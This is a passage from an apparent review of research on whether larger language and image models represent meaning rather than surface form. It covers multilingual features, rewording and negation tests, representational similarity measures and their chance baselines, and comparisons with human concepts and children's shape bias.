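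High overlap between languages did not guarantee that the shared features had the same effect in each. Bogdanov and Huang trained a second set of autoencoders to give similar features for the same problem in every language, which raised similarity at nearly every layer. They then swapped the values of shared features between languages and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. With the new autoencoders, each swapped feature changed the probabilities less at all 25 Qwen layers tested, but more at all 16 Gemma layers. Overlap could likewise rise with model size without the languages becoming more interchangeable inside the model.

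Models may need a minimum size before shared features collect in their middle layers. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2026) found that features were most multilingual in the middle of a 12-layer model with 178 million parameters and of Llama 3.2 1B, but found no such pattern in a 4-layer model with 69 million parameters. However, the 4-layer model was trained only on simple children's stories, and four layers leave little room for a separate middle. The pattern also appeared in a 12-layer model trained without any English, so shared features do not require English as a go-between.

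### Specialised features in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B

*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, investigated whether the most specialised features follow form or meaning. It compared GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, with Gemma 2 9B on 688 short texts. Most items came in three forms, such as "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight".

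For each combination of topic and form, the analysis picked the five features that responded most selectively to it. If these features depended on meaning, the same ones should appear for all three forms of simple mathematics. The average Jaccard similarity between forms was only 0.15 in GPT-2 Small and 0.18 in Gemma. With five features on each list, one shared feature gives 0.11 and two give 0.25, so the forms typically shared one or two. In both models, about a third of the pairs shared none. On this measure, Gemma's features depended on form almost as much as GPT-2 Small's, although Gemma is about 70 times as large.

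Comparing the full set of active features gave a different result. Texts on the same topic were more alike than texts on different topics. Their average cosine similarity was 0.50, against 0.14 for different topics, in GPT-2 Small, and 0.83 against 0.70 in Gemma. The post attributes Gemma's smaller gap to the model having many more features active at once. Gemma did better on two other measures of clustering.

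But clustering by topic is weak evidence of clustering by meaning here. The seven topics include "formal", "social" and "conversational", which are largely styles of writing, so a model could group these texts by style. A better test would measure whether "8-3" is closer to "Eight minus three" than to "5x3", which has the same form but a different meaning. The models also differ in developer, year and autoencoder. The comparison does show that specialised features tied to form can persist in a model of 9 billion parameters, and that a study's answer may depend on which features it counts.

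### Rewording a question and comparing the answers

Other studies look at a model's answers instead of its internal states. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, gave reworded tests to 23 models with about 0.3B to 235B parameters. They had a language model replace words with synonyms in one version of each test and rearrange the sentences in another. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average and rearrangement by 1.6.

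Larger models' MMLU scores fell by more points when synonyms replaced words in the questions, but their original scores were also higher. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the last column of the table divides each model's loss by the number of points its original score was above 25%.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Points lost with synonyms | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
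| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8 | 2.7 | 20% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2 | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2 | 8.7 | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5 | 9.5 | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0 | 7.0 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 8.1 | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4 | 9.3 | 17% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0 | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3 30B | 77.2 | 8.4 | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5 | 9.4 | 16% |

After this correction, size makes no difference in the Gemma family and helps somewhat in the other two. The smallest Gemma model (270M) scored below chance, so nothing can be concluded from the fact that its score didn't drop.

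The result also depends on the task. On SQuAD, where each question comes with a passage containing the answer, the four larger Gemma models each lost a little over 4 points. On AMEGA, a set of open-ended clinical questions scored out of 50, the 270M model lost 4.0 of its 15.7 points and the 27B model lost 1.2 of 35.4. Kostić and colleagues conclude that robustness does not consistently improve with size.

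Poor synonyms may explain part of the loss. In one example, the correct answer to a question about Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". "Hierarchy of needs" is the name of Maslow's theory, so a student who knew the theory well might also hesitate over the reworded answer. Without human scores on the same reworded questions, we can't tell how much of the loss reflects a reliance on surface form.

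Other rewording tests don't favour larger models either. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) found that larger models within a family were less stable when reasoning problems changed in form but not in content. For medical questions, *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) concluded that neither parameter count nor medical training alone accounts for stability. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) compared models' English and Spanish scores on a science test. Scoring each answer option in several paraphrases instead of one cut the gap between the languages from 4.4 to 1.9 points for a 72B model and from 4.0 to 2.7 for a 120B model. Even at these sizes, part of the apparent language gap was therefore due to phrasing.

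### Adding "not"

Size helps more when a small change in wording reverses the meaning. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid is a correct answer to the second question. They measured how often a model's answer changed, counting only the questions it had first answered correctly.

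Gemma 3 changed its answer in 39% of cases at 4B, 47% at 12B and 63% at 27B. The rate rose at each step on five of the six sets of questions. When the models changed their answers, the new answers were nearly always of the right type, such as another city. But the 27B model still repeated the original answer more than a third of the time. Two current commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, did no better than the 27B model, changing their answers in 60% and 48% of cases. Qwen3.5-9B, at 53%, did better than the larger Gemma 3 12B. Each model's rate covers a different set of questions, because larger models answered more of the original questions correctly.

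A model that repeats "Madrid" may still have registered the "not". *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that adding a negation shifted models' preferences in the right direction even when the shift was too small to change the answer. Findings by Yoon and colleagues may help explain why it can be too small. "Not" weakens the parts of the model that retrieve the original answer and strengthens a favoured alternative, such as Paris, but the more confident a model is in the original answer, the more often it repeats that answer. In the 12B model, subtracting the average effect of negation from the activation at the end of the prompt brought back the original answer in up to 49% of cases, so the model does use the negation signal.

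The models' internal signal for negation appears to be independent of language. In six open models, *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) took the direction that separates negated from plain sentences in one language and used it to add or remove negation in others, including Vietnamese and Chinese. The remaining errors on negated questions may therefore come less from failing to represent "not" than from strong associations that outweigh it. Similarly, truth probes on larger Llama models transferred better than those on smaller ones to negated statements, where association and truth conflict.

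### Sentences that share words but not meaning

The hardest tests use sentences that share words but differ in meaning. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors". In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) trained several older language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They scored each model by taking its accuracy on pairs where word overlap gives the right answer and subtracting its accuracy on pairs where overlap gives the wrong one. A high score means the model relies on overlap.

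After one pass through the training examples, the smaller version of the RoBERTa model scored 89.7 and the larger version scored 18.4. Their accuracy on an ordinary test differed by only about two points (85.9% and 87.8%), so nearly all of this difference would have been missed on a standard benchmark. After six passes, the smaller version's score had fallen to 21.2, close to the larger version's score after one. More training had nearly the same effect as more parameters, which suggests that the larger model was further along the same course of learning.

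Size made little difference to paraphrase judgments, however. The models had to recognize that "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" are different questions. The larger version of RoBERTa scored lower than the smaller one after one pass (76.0 against 84.4), but slightly higher after six (70.9 against 68.2). Evidently, a model can stop relying on shared words in one task and still rely on them in another.

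The models above had special training for each task. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested four models trained only to predict words: BERT (110 million parameters), GPT-2 Small (117 million), Llama 2 (7 billion) and Persimmon (8 billion). It compared their activations for 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with their activations for two variants of each sentence. The first variant expresses the same meaning with a different structure, as in "The author was saved by the lawyer". The second swaps the two nouns, as in "The author saved the lawyer", which reverses the meaning without changing the structure.

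In all four models, and across layers, the original sentence was closer to the reversed sentence than to the passive one. The 117 people who rated the similarity of such pairs judged the passive sentence to be closer. A roughly 60-fold increase in model size did not change the models' order, although the effect was somewhat less consistent from sentence to sentence in the two larger models. In a second experiment with more varied sentences, classifiers found little information in the activations about who did what to whom. Some of BERT's attention heads, the units that pass information between words, did carry this information.

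The comparison slightly favors people, because the raters read both sentences of a pair together and could check who saved whom, while the models processed each sentence alone. Deng's paraphrase experiment showed how much this can matter. Denning's result is therefore strong evidence that structure and wording dominate the models' representations of sentences processed separately, but weaker evidence that the models cannot work out who did what to whom.

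Training a model specifically to represent sentences by meaning only partly stops it from relying on wording. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* tested two such models, with 8B and 12B parameters, on sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a misleading sentence with mostly the same words as the original but a different meaning. The models were almost always right when the misleading sentence named a different person or place. They did much worse when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as which object was on top of the other.

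## Comparing how models and people arrange concepts by similarity

Researchers can give a model many different items, such as animals and vehicles, and measure how close together its activations for them are. The pattern of these distances is called the model's representational geometry. Two models can have matching geometries even if they have different numbers of layers or take different kinds of input, so researchers can compare a small model with a large one, a text model with an image model, or a model with people.

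### Three ways to compare two maps

Suppose an image model processes pictures of five things and a language model processes their captions. To keep the arithmetic short, each made-up activation below is a single number, so the distance between two items is the difference between their numbers.

| Item | Image model | Language model | Nearest two (image) | Nearest two (language) | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
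| Cat | 0 | 3 | dog, horse | dog, bus | 1 |
| Dog | 1 | 2 | cat, horse | cat, horse | 2 |
| Horse | 3 | 0 | dog, cat | dog, cat | 2 |
| Car | 10 | 6 | bus, horse | bus, cat | 1 |
| Bus | 12 | 5 | car, horse | car, cat | 1 |

The simplest measure counts shared neighbours. For each item i, one finds its k nearest neighbours in both models and takes the fraction that match, then averages over all n items:

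score = (1/n) Σ |N_image(i) ∩ N_language(i)| / k

Here k is 2, and 7 of the 10 neighbours match, so the score is 0.7. Unrelated maps would score k/(n − 1) = 2/4 = 0.5 on average, so 0.7 is only 0.2 above chance.

Another measure, representational similarity analysis (RSA), correlates the distances between all ten pairs of items in one model with the same distances in the other. In this example the correlation is 0.45.

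Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses products instead of distances. One subtracts the average activation from every activation, then multiplies each pair of activations together. This gives a five-by-five table for each model, K and L, and CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / (√Σ K_ij² × √Σ L_ij²)

For these five items it is 0.56.

The measures respond to different things. If the image model placed the car at 100 and the bus at 102, every item would keep the same neighbours, so the neighbour score would stay at 0.7. But the correlation of distances would rise to 0.64 and CKA to 0.75, because the wide gap between animals and vehicles would outweigh the smaller differences.

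### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks with different training data, goals and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Here the shadows are pictures and texts, and the hypothesis is that larger models recover more of the world that produces them.

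Agreement between text and image models would be especially relevant to the question of form and meaning. A photograph and its caption have the scene in common, but the caption has no colour or texture, and most photographs contain no words. So if an image model represents two harbour photographs similarly and a language model represents their captions similarly, the two models cannot be responding to the same surface feature.

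Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and found each one's ten nearest neighbours in image models of several sizes and in language models from three families. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest share of neighbours in common. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the image models. Because they ranked the language models by prediction skill, the result does not separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of training. The highest score for any pair was only 0.16, meaning that fewer than two neighbours in ten matched, although chance would give about 0.01. They left open whether 0.16 indicates weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

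They suggest that larger models converge because they can represent more possible solutions and so are more likely to find the best one. Training on many tasks also leaves fewer solutions that work for all of them, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. For an idealised model that learns which observations occur near each other, they derived what the shared map would contain. Up to a constant, the similarity of observations a and b would be

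log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))]

This quantity is called pointwise mutual information. If boats appear in 2% of all scenes and 20% of harbour scenes, the pointwise mutual information of "boat" and "harbour" is log 10. If every event had one picture and one description, these probabilities would be the same in pictures and in text, and both kinds of model would learn the same map. Real pictures and texts do not correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a picture. They also found that agreement between the two kinds of model increased when captions were more detailed.

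### How larger models can score higher by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that similarity scores can rise with model size even when the models do not become more alike. One cause is width, the number of values in an activation (d). For n items, two unrelated models have a CKA score of the order of d/n, rather than 0. For purely random activations of equal width, the score is about d/(n + d). In the Wikipedia comparison, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8, which would give chance scores of 0.16 to 0.89 by this formula. Real activations are less random, so their baselines are lower, but these baselines still rise with width. The baseline for shared neighbours, k/(n − 1), does not depend on width.

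The other cause is depth. A 12-layer and a 24-layer model have 288 pairs of layers to compare, while a 40-layer and an 80-layer model have 3,200. The highest of 3,200 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 288. Gröger and colleagues derive a bound on this effect that grows slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs.

Their remedy, null calibration, measures what chance would produce for each pair of models:

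1. Compute the score with every picture matched to its own caption, keeping the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle the captions, using the same shuffle at every layer, and again keep the best pair of layers. Repeat this many times.
3. Find the threshold τ that only about 5% of these scores exceed.
4. Rescale the original score s so that anything at or below the threshold counts as 0 and a perfect score is still 1:

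calibrated score = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

For example, suppose two small models score 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, and two large ones score 0.60 with a threshold of 0.55. The large models' raw score is twice as high, but their calibrated score is slightly lower, at 0.11 compared with 0.13.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models. Before calibration, CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language models' ranking by skill. After calibration, the correlation was 0.45, and they found no systematic rise in CKA with model size. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Distances between nearby items did not agree after calibration, so the models had increasingly similar neighbours but not at similar distances. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Aristotle, Plato's student.

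The critique undermines the idea that the whole arrangement of items becomes the same in larger models. It does not undermine the narrower main result from 2024, because Huh and colleagues based that result on shared neighbours. They also tried CKA and found only a very weak trend.

### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that this comparison mixed up two differences between the measures. Shared neighbours are a local measure that ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is a global measure that depends on them. Either difference could explain why the two measures gave contrasting results.

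To separate the two, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores exact distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. A tree for n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the fraction of links that two models share. In the five-item example, the image model's tree links cat to dog, dog to horse, horse to car and car to bus. The language model's tree is the same except that it links cat to bus instead of horse to car. Three of the four links match, so the score is 0.75.

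Across the same 204 pairs of models, agreement between trees generally increased with model size within each family, even after calibration. It also closely tracked the neighbour score (rank correlation 0.968). You et al. concluded that models converge on which items are related at both local and global scales.

They then gave each shared neighbour or link a weight that depended on how well its distance matched in the two models:

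weight = exp(−|log(distance in one model / distance in the other)| / τ)

Here τ sets how strict the comparison is and is unrelated to the threshold in null calibration. The table shows how much of the original agreement remained.

| Strictness (τ) | Weight if distances differ by 10% | Neighbour agreement left | Tree agreement left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances ignored | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
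| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | below 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some of this fall is unavoidable, because a stricter rule can only lower the score. But as the rule became stricter, the score also rose less steeply with model size, for both neighbours and trees. Exact distances therefore converge much less than relations do.

The correlation of 0.968 is weaker evidence of convergence at the global scale than it appears. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links, so the two measures are bound to overlap. In the five-item example, the three shared links all join nearest neighbours, and the one that differs is the only link between animals and vehicles. Scoring only the links that join separate clusters would be a stricter test of global agreement.

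*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes recording every similarity criterion that two models meet, instead of choosing one measure. This would at least make clear which claim of convergence a result supports.

### Broad categories and fine detail

The size of the set also affects what counts as a neighbour. The nearest match to a photograph of a sports car may be any other car if the set has only 1,024 varied pictures. In a set of millions, an image model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model can find a caption about the same make.

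Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by searching for neighbours in larger sets. With ten neighbours, agreement between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. Pairs of models of the same kind scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger sets, so the measure still worked there. When the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the set, agreement between image and language models stayed stable.

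Ten neighbours are about 1% of a 1,024-item set, so Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" agreement in earlier studies was agreement about broad categories. Among a million items, the trend with language-model skill disappeared when they compared ten neighbours and returned when they compared 1% of the set. The trend also levelled off in recent language models when Koepke and colleagues ranked them by tests of reasoning and knowledge, though it partly continued when they used older tests of prediction and common sense.

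More detailed captions narrowed the gap between text and image models, but the gains stopped at about 100 to 250 words, so short captions were probably not the only problem. However, a mismatch on fine detail does not show that either model fails to represent meaning. A car's pose is part of its appearance, and an image model that used pose to choose among cars would choose differently from a language model even if both had the same concept of a car.

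### Whether similar maps have to be based on meaning

Text and image models cannot share a surface feature, but the surface features they use can correlate. For example, an image model might group beach photographs by their bands of blue and yellow, while a language model groups the captions by the word "beach". Each photograph and its caption would then have matching neighbours, even though both models relied on surface features. Researchers could help rule this out by comparing models on captions that share words but describe different scenes, and on scenes that share colours but show different things.

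Two language models have even more surface information in common, because they learn from similar text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows that simple statistics on which words occur near each other shape the maps of both older word-vector models and transformers. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) found that language models represented a sentence more similarly when its wording was more predictable, even after accounting for word frequency and aspects of meaning. Predictability had a modest effect (an average partial correlation of 0.19), but it was the strongest predictor tested.

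Co-occurrence also partly reflects meaning. "Boat" and "harbour" occur together in text because boats are in harbours. Huh and colleagues found that colours have a similar arrangement whether it is derived from words in text, neighbouring colours in photographs, or human perception. A model can therefore learn something about the world from surface statistics alone. But these statistics do not distinguish "The lawyer visited the doctors" from "The doctors visited the lawyer", which use the same words. Most maps of concepts contain single nouns or whole captions, so they rarely test whether a model distinguishes such sentences.

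Ait Hou and Hwa provide more direct evidence that models can share a bias toward form. They found that form outweighed meaning in nine models ranging from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Two such models could arrange concepts in very similar ways because both are sensitive to wording.

Greater similarity does not always go with greater success either. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Average CKA between models was 0.90 on problems that most of them failed and 0.83 on problems that most of them solved. The gap was about the same when the researchers included two models with 70 billion parameters or more. In mathematics, however, models were more alike on the easier problems. If models became alike by representing the world correctly, one would expect them to be most alike where they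 succeed, although understanding a problem is not the same as solving it.

Usama and Chang also found that untrained models, with random parameters, were more alike (0.86) than trained ones (0.61). Untrained models have learned no meanings, so this similarity must come from the inputs, the architecture or chance. Chance may account for much of it, since by the formula above, random activations with 2,000 numbers for each of 200 problems would score about 0.91. The result for failed and solved problems is more reliable, because measuring shared neighbours gave the same difference (0.65 against 0.58).

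*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection called the disjunction problem. Suppose a state occurs when a model processes horses, and sometimes when it processes cows in poor light. The state could represent "horse", with occasional errors, or "horse or dimly lit cow". Statistics about when the state occurs do not settle which of these it represents. The paper recommends studying how models use their representations in tasks, which similarity scores do not measure.

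### How consistent a model's concepts are

People's similarity judgements are a more useful standard for models, because they reflect what the words mean to people. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison, used 30 words, half for tools and half for reptiles and amphibians. People listed the features of each thing, chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, or rated pairs for similarity from 1 to 7. Although the feature lists came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the other judgements from English speakers in the United States, the similarity maps made from any two tasks shared 72% to 96% of their variation.

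The researchers gave the same tasks to GPT-3, then one of the most capable language models. The table shows the share of variation in each human map that GPT-3's maps accounted for.

| GPT-3's task | Human feature lists | Human choices | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature lists | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Choices | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

GPT-3's ratings also accounted for less than half of the variation in the maps made from its feature lists and choices. Suresh and colleagues concluded that the model had no stable core of concepts behind its answers. But those two maps shared 72% of their variation with each other, the same as the least similar pair of human maps. Most of the inconsistency came from the ratings, so GPT-3 may simply have been poor at using a seven-point scale.

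The study did not test whether model size matters. It included two of Google's FLAN models on some of the tasks, but these differ from GPT-3 in design and training as well as size. All of these models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly useful as a warning that a model's arrangement of concepts can depend on the task used to measure it.

### Categories, typical members and compression

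Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, made a much larger comparison using data from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s. In these experiments, people judged how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories, such as how good an example of furniture a chair is. The researchers took activations for the items from more than 40 models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters, then sorted the activations into clusters. They measured how well the clusters matched the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings.

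Every model scored above chance, with an average of about 0.55 at each model's best layer. Model size predicted the score poorly. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models about 100 times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed list of numbers, scored nearly as high as the best recent models.

Shani and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture. BERT is an encoder, which uses the words on both sides of a position, while most recent language models are decoders, which use only earlier words and predict the next one. But the two types also differ in training goal and training text, and the encoders in the study were few and small. The comparison shows that human-like categories don't require a large model, but it can't establish that architecture caused the difference.

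The models did worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so the researchers checked whether "robin" was closer to "bird" in each model. In the embedding table, the correlation with human ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most decoders. Correlations were even lower in the layers that separated categories best. These results provide little evidence about whether models have made a characteristic-to-defining shift, because a high correlation would mean that a model is sensitive to typical features, which younger children rely on when they call a nice old stranger a grandpa.

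Shani and colleagues also asked whether models and people make the same trade-off between simple categories and detail. They scored each grouping of N items by adding two costs:

cost = [log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n_c log₂ n_c] + average squared distance from the group's centre

Here n_c is the number of items in group c. The first quantity is lower when there are fewer, larger groups. For eight items, it is 3 − 2 = 1 bit with two groups of four and 3 − 1 = 2 bits with four pairs. The second quantity is lower when the items in each group are close together, which usually takes more groups. Clusters from every model had a lower total than the human categories. The researchers concluded that models compress concepts more, whereas people keep details that help them reason flexibly.

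The measure does not fully support that conclusion. Calculating the second cost requires activations, but people supplied only categories. The k-means clustering method works by reducing this same cost, so its clusters have an advantage over categories that people made for other purposes. The cost also had no clear relationship with a model's performance on a general knowledge test.

Training had a clearer effect on categories. Across 57 checkpoints of OLMo-7B, agreement with human categories rose from almost nothing to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps, then improved slowly. Meanwhile, the layer with the best agreement moved from layer 29 to layer 23. Comparing only finished models would miss the early rise in agreement.

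### Concepts from definitions

Single words can be ambiguous and are unusual inputs for a language model, so Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used descriptions instead in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. Each prompt gave several descriptions, each followed by the word it defined, and ended with a new description whose word was missing. They used the activation from which the model predicted that word. "Earth's natural satellite" and a description of a glowing object in the night sky should both lead to "moon", so the task requires a model to find the same concept behind different wording.

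LLaMA3-70B gave the exact word for a described concept 80% of the time after one example and 89% after 24. Its arrangement of the concepts also became more stable, with its correlation to the arrangement formed after 120 examples rising from 0.80 to 0.97. Results were consistent when Xu and colleagues used different descriptions of the same concept, but the model's answers got worse when the words in a description were scrambled.

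The map agreed well with human judgements. On word pairs that people had rated for similarity, its correlation with the ratings was 0.78, compared with 0.46 for FastText, a word-vector method like Word2Vec. People rated similarity rather than association, so "coffee" and "cup" should score low even though they often go together. The map also placed 91% of objects in the right human category, compared with 78% for FastText.

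When people chose the odd one out of three pictured objects, the model's map predicted their choice 52% of the time. Chance is 33%, and the best possible score is about 68% because people differ in their choices. The model did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture. Some of the gap therefore reflects surface features that people use and the model was never given, so even a map that matched people perfectly would not be based purely on meaning.

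Xu and colleagues tested 67 models, and larger ones generally did better at finding the right word. Models with more parameters and training text also tended to arrange concepts more like LLaMA3-70B did. But this comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of more training. It also used a large model as the standard, so it shows that larger models resemble one another more, which doesn't mean they all resemble people more.

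The results seem to conflict with those of Shani and colleagues, who found that old word vectors rivalled recent models. Differences in input may explain much of this. A decoder that reads only "moon" gets little information about the concept or the task, while a full definition and several examples specify both. Children's answers likewise depended heavily on how the experimenter questioned them.

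### Whether size predicts agreement with people

Studies that examined this question more directly have had conflicting results. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that models agreed more with people about the similarity of concepts when they were larger, had wider layers, were trained on more data, or were further trained to follow instructions. Vocabulary size made no difference. Model size, width and amount of data tend to increase together, so it is hard to tell which of them matters.

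*ExpertLens* (2025) found that a model's size had almost no effect on how well its similarities between concepts matched people's. It identified the units in a model that respond most selectively to each concept, then measured how much these sets of units overlapped for each pair of concepts. This overlap matched human similarity ratings about equally well in models with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, and only slightly less well in one with 70 million.

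*Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) suggests how both results could be right. It tested models on which of two terms is more similar to a third. How closely the models' answers matched people's choices depended on model size, but how closely their internal maps matched did not. Larger models may have information similar to that in smaller models but be better at using it to answer a question. In the spelling probes, too, larger models had more of the answer available only when the prompt asked for it.

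Agreement with people can also come from one broad property of the words. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that much of the match between models' maps and human judgements reflected concreteness, the degree to which a word refers to something people can see or touch. Most models' maps also reflected word frequency, while GPT-2's reflected word length and spelling. To test the effect of size, researchers would need to match words on all of these properties. Otherwise, a larger model could agree better with people just by separating concrete words like "hammer" more clearly from abstract ones like "justice". The gap between animals and vehicles raised the scores in the five-item example in the same way.

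## Image models set beside children of different ages

When two surface features of an image suggest different names, researchers can see which one a child or a network relies on. Most of these studies set shape against texture, and they borrow the term "shape bias" from research on how children learn words.

### Two tests of shape bias

Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones introduced the term "shape bias" in 1988. In experiments like theirs, a child sees an unfamiliar object with an invented name, such as "dax", and decides which other objects are also daxes. One has the same shape as the first, while others match it only in colour, texture or size. From about the age of two, children tend to choose the one with the same shape. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* points out that the task takes little skill in analysing shapes, because the objects are simple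 and the shapes match exactly. Children mainly need to know that shape is the property most likely to matter for a name.

The cue-conflict test, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses familiar things instead. A technique called style transfer redraws one picture with the texture of another, to give, for example, a cat with an elephant's skin. A person or a network then assigns the picture to one of 16 categories. "Cat" counts as a shape answer and "elephant" as a texture answer:

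shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

All other answers are left out. The word-learning test measures how someone extends a new name to new objects, while the cue-conflict test measures which cue someone uses to recognise a category they already know, so a high score on one does not guarantee a high score on the other.

### Children and networks on the same pictures

Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, gave the cue-conflict test to 52 children and three adults. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and the participant pointed to one of 16 icons. The researchers gave the same pictures to five networks trained on between 1.3 million and 3.6 billion images.

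| Group or network | Training images | Shape answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 4–6 (21 children) | | 87.6 |
| Ages 7–9 (11 children) | | 90.9 |
| Ages 10–12 (12 children) | | 93.5 |
| Ages 13–15 (8 children) | | 93.2 |
| Adults (3) | | 96.7 |
| VGG-19 | 1.3 million | 8.0 |
| ResNeXt | 1.3 million | 25.5 |
| BiT-M | 14 million | 57.2 |
| SWSL | 940 million | 55.9 |
| SWAG | 3.6 billion | 45 or 35 |

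The published figures for SWAG are 45% shape and 65% texture. They add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong. If the texture figure is correct, the shape figure should be 35%. With either shape figure, SWAG chose shape less often than two networks trained on far fewer images, so shape bias did not rise steadily with training data. VGG-19 and ResNeXt were trained on the same number of images and still differed by about 18 points. The networks also vary in design and training method, and Huber and colleagues picked them to span different amounts of data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

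Huber and colleagues found no evidence that children change their strategy as they grow up. The share of shape answers rises by nine points between the youngest group and the adults, but with only three adults this could easily be chance. Some of the rise may also come from learning the categories. In the study's other experiments, 4- to 6-year-olds recognised only 36% of clear pictures of clocks, compared with 97% for adults, and a child who does not recognise a clock's outline cannot give the shape answer. The change with age is also small compared with the difference between children and networks.

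The study also compared errors on photographs with added noise. Two observers who are usually right will agree on many pictures by chance, so the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two observers who are each right 80% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of pictures by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. On the noisy pictures, kappa averaged 0.36 between people of different ages and 0.13 between people and networks. Networks tended to fail on different pictures from the ones that both children and adults got wrong, even though some were as accurate as adults.

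Children's strong preference for shape probably doesn't come from having seen more images than the models. Huber and colleagues estimate that a five-year-old has seen between about 11 million and 85 million images. BiT-M trained on its 14 million images 30 times, for a total of 420 million viewings, and SWAG had 7.2 billion. The estimate for children depends on what counts as a new image, and a child's experience is continuous and includes touch and sound.

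### A test closer to the one used with children

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, argued that the cue-conflict test differs too much from the word-learning test to support a comparison with children's shape bias. In the cue-conflict test, style transfer covers both the object and the background with texture, which makes the outline harder to see. The test also uses familiar categories and requires the network to name a picture instead of matching it to another.

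Their version used sets of three pictures: an anchor, one with the same shape and one with the same texture. They took each network's activations from the layer before its output and calculated the cosine similarity between the anchor and each of the other two pictures. If the anchor was more similar to the picture with the same shape, they counted a shape choice.

The first experiment gradually faded the background texture in Geirhos's pictures. With the full background, a standard ResNet-50 network made shape choices in only 2% of trials. On plain white, it made slightly more shape choices than texture choices. Several other networks reached 70% to 80% shape choices, including CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. A ResNet-50 trained without labels, using a method called DINO, reached nearly 100%. In a second experiment, the preference for shape persisted when the size and position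 of the objects changed.

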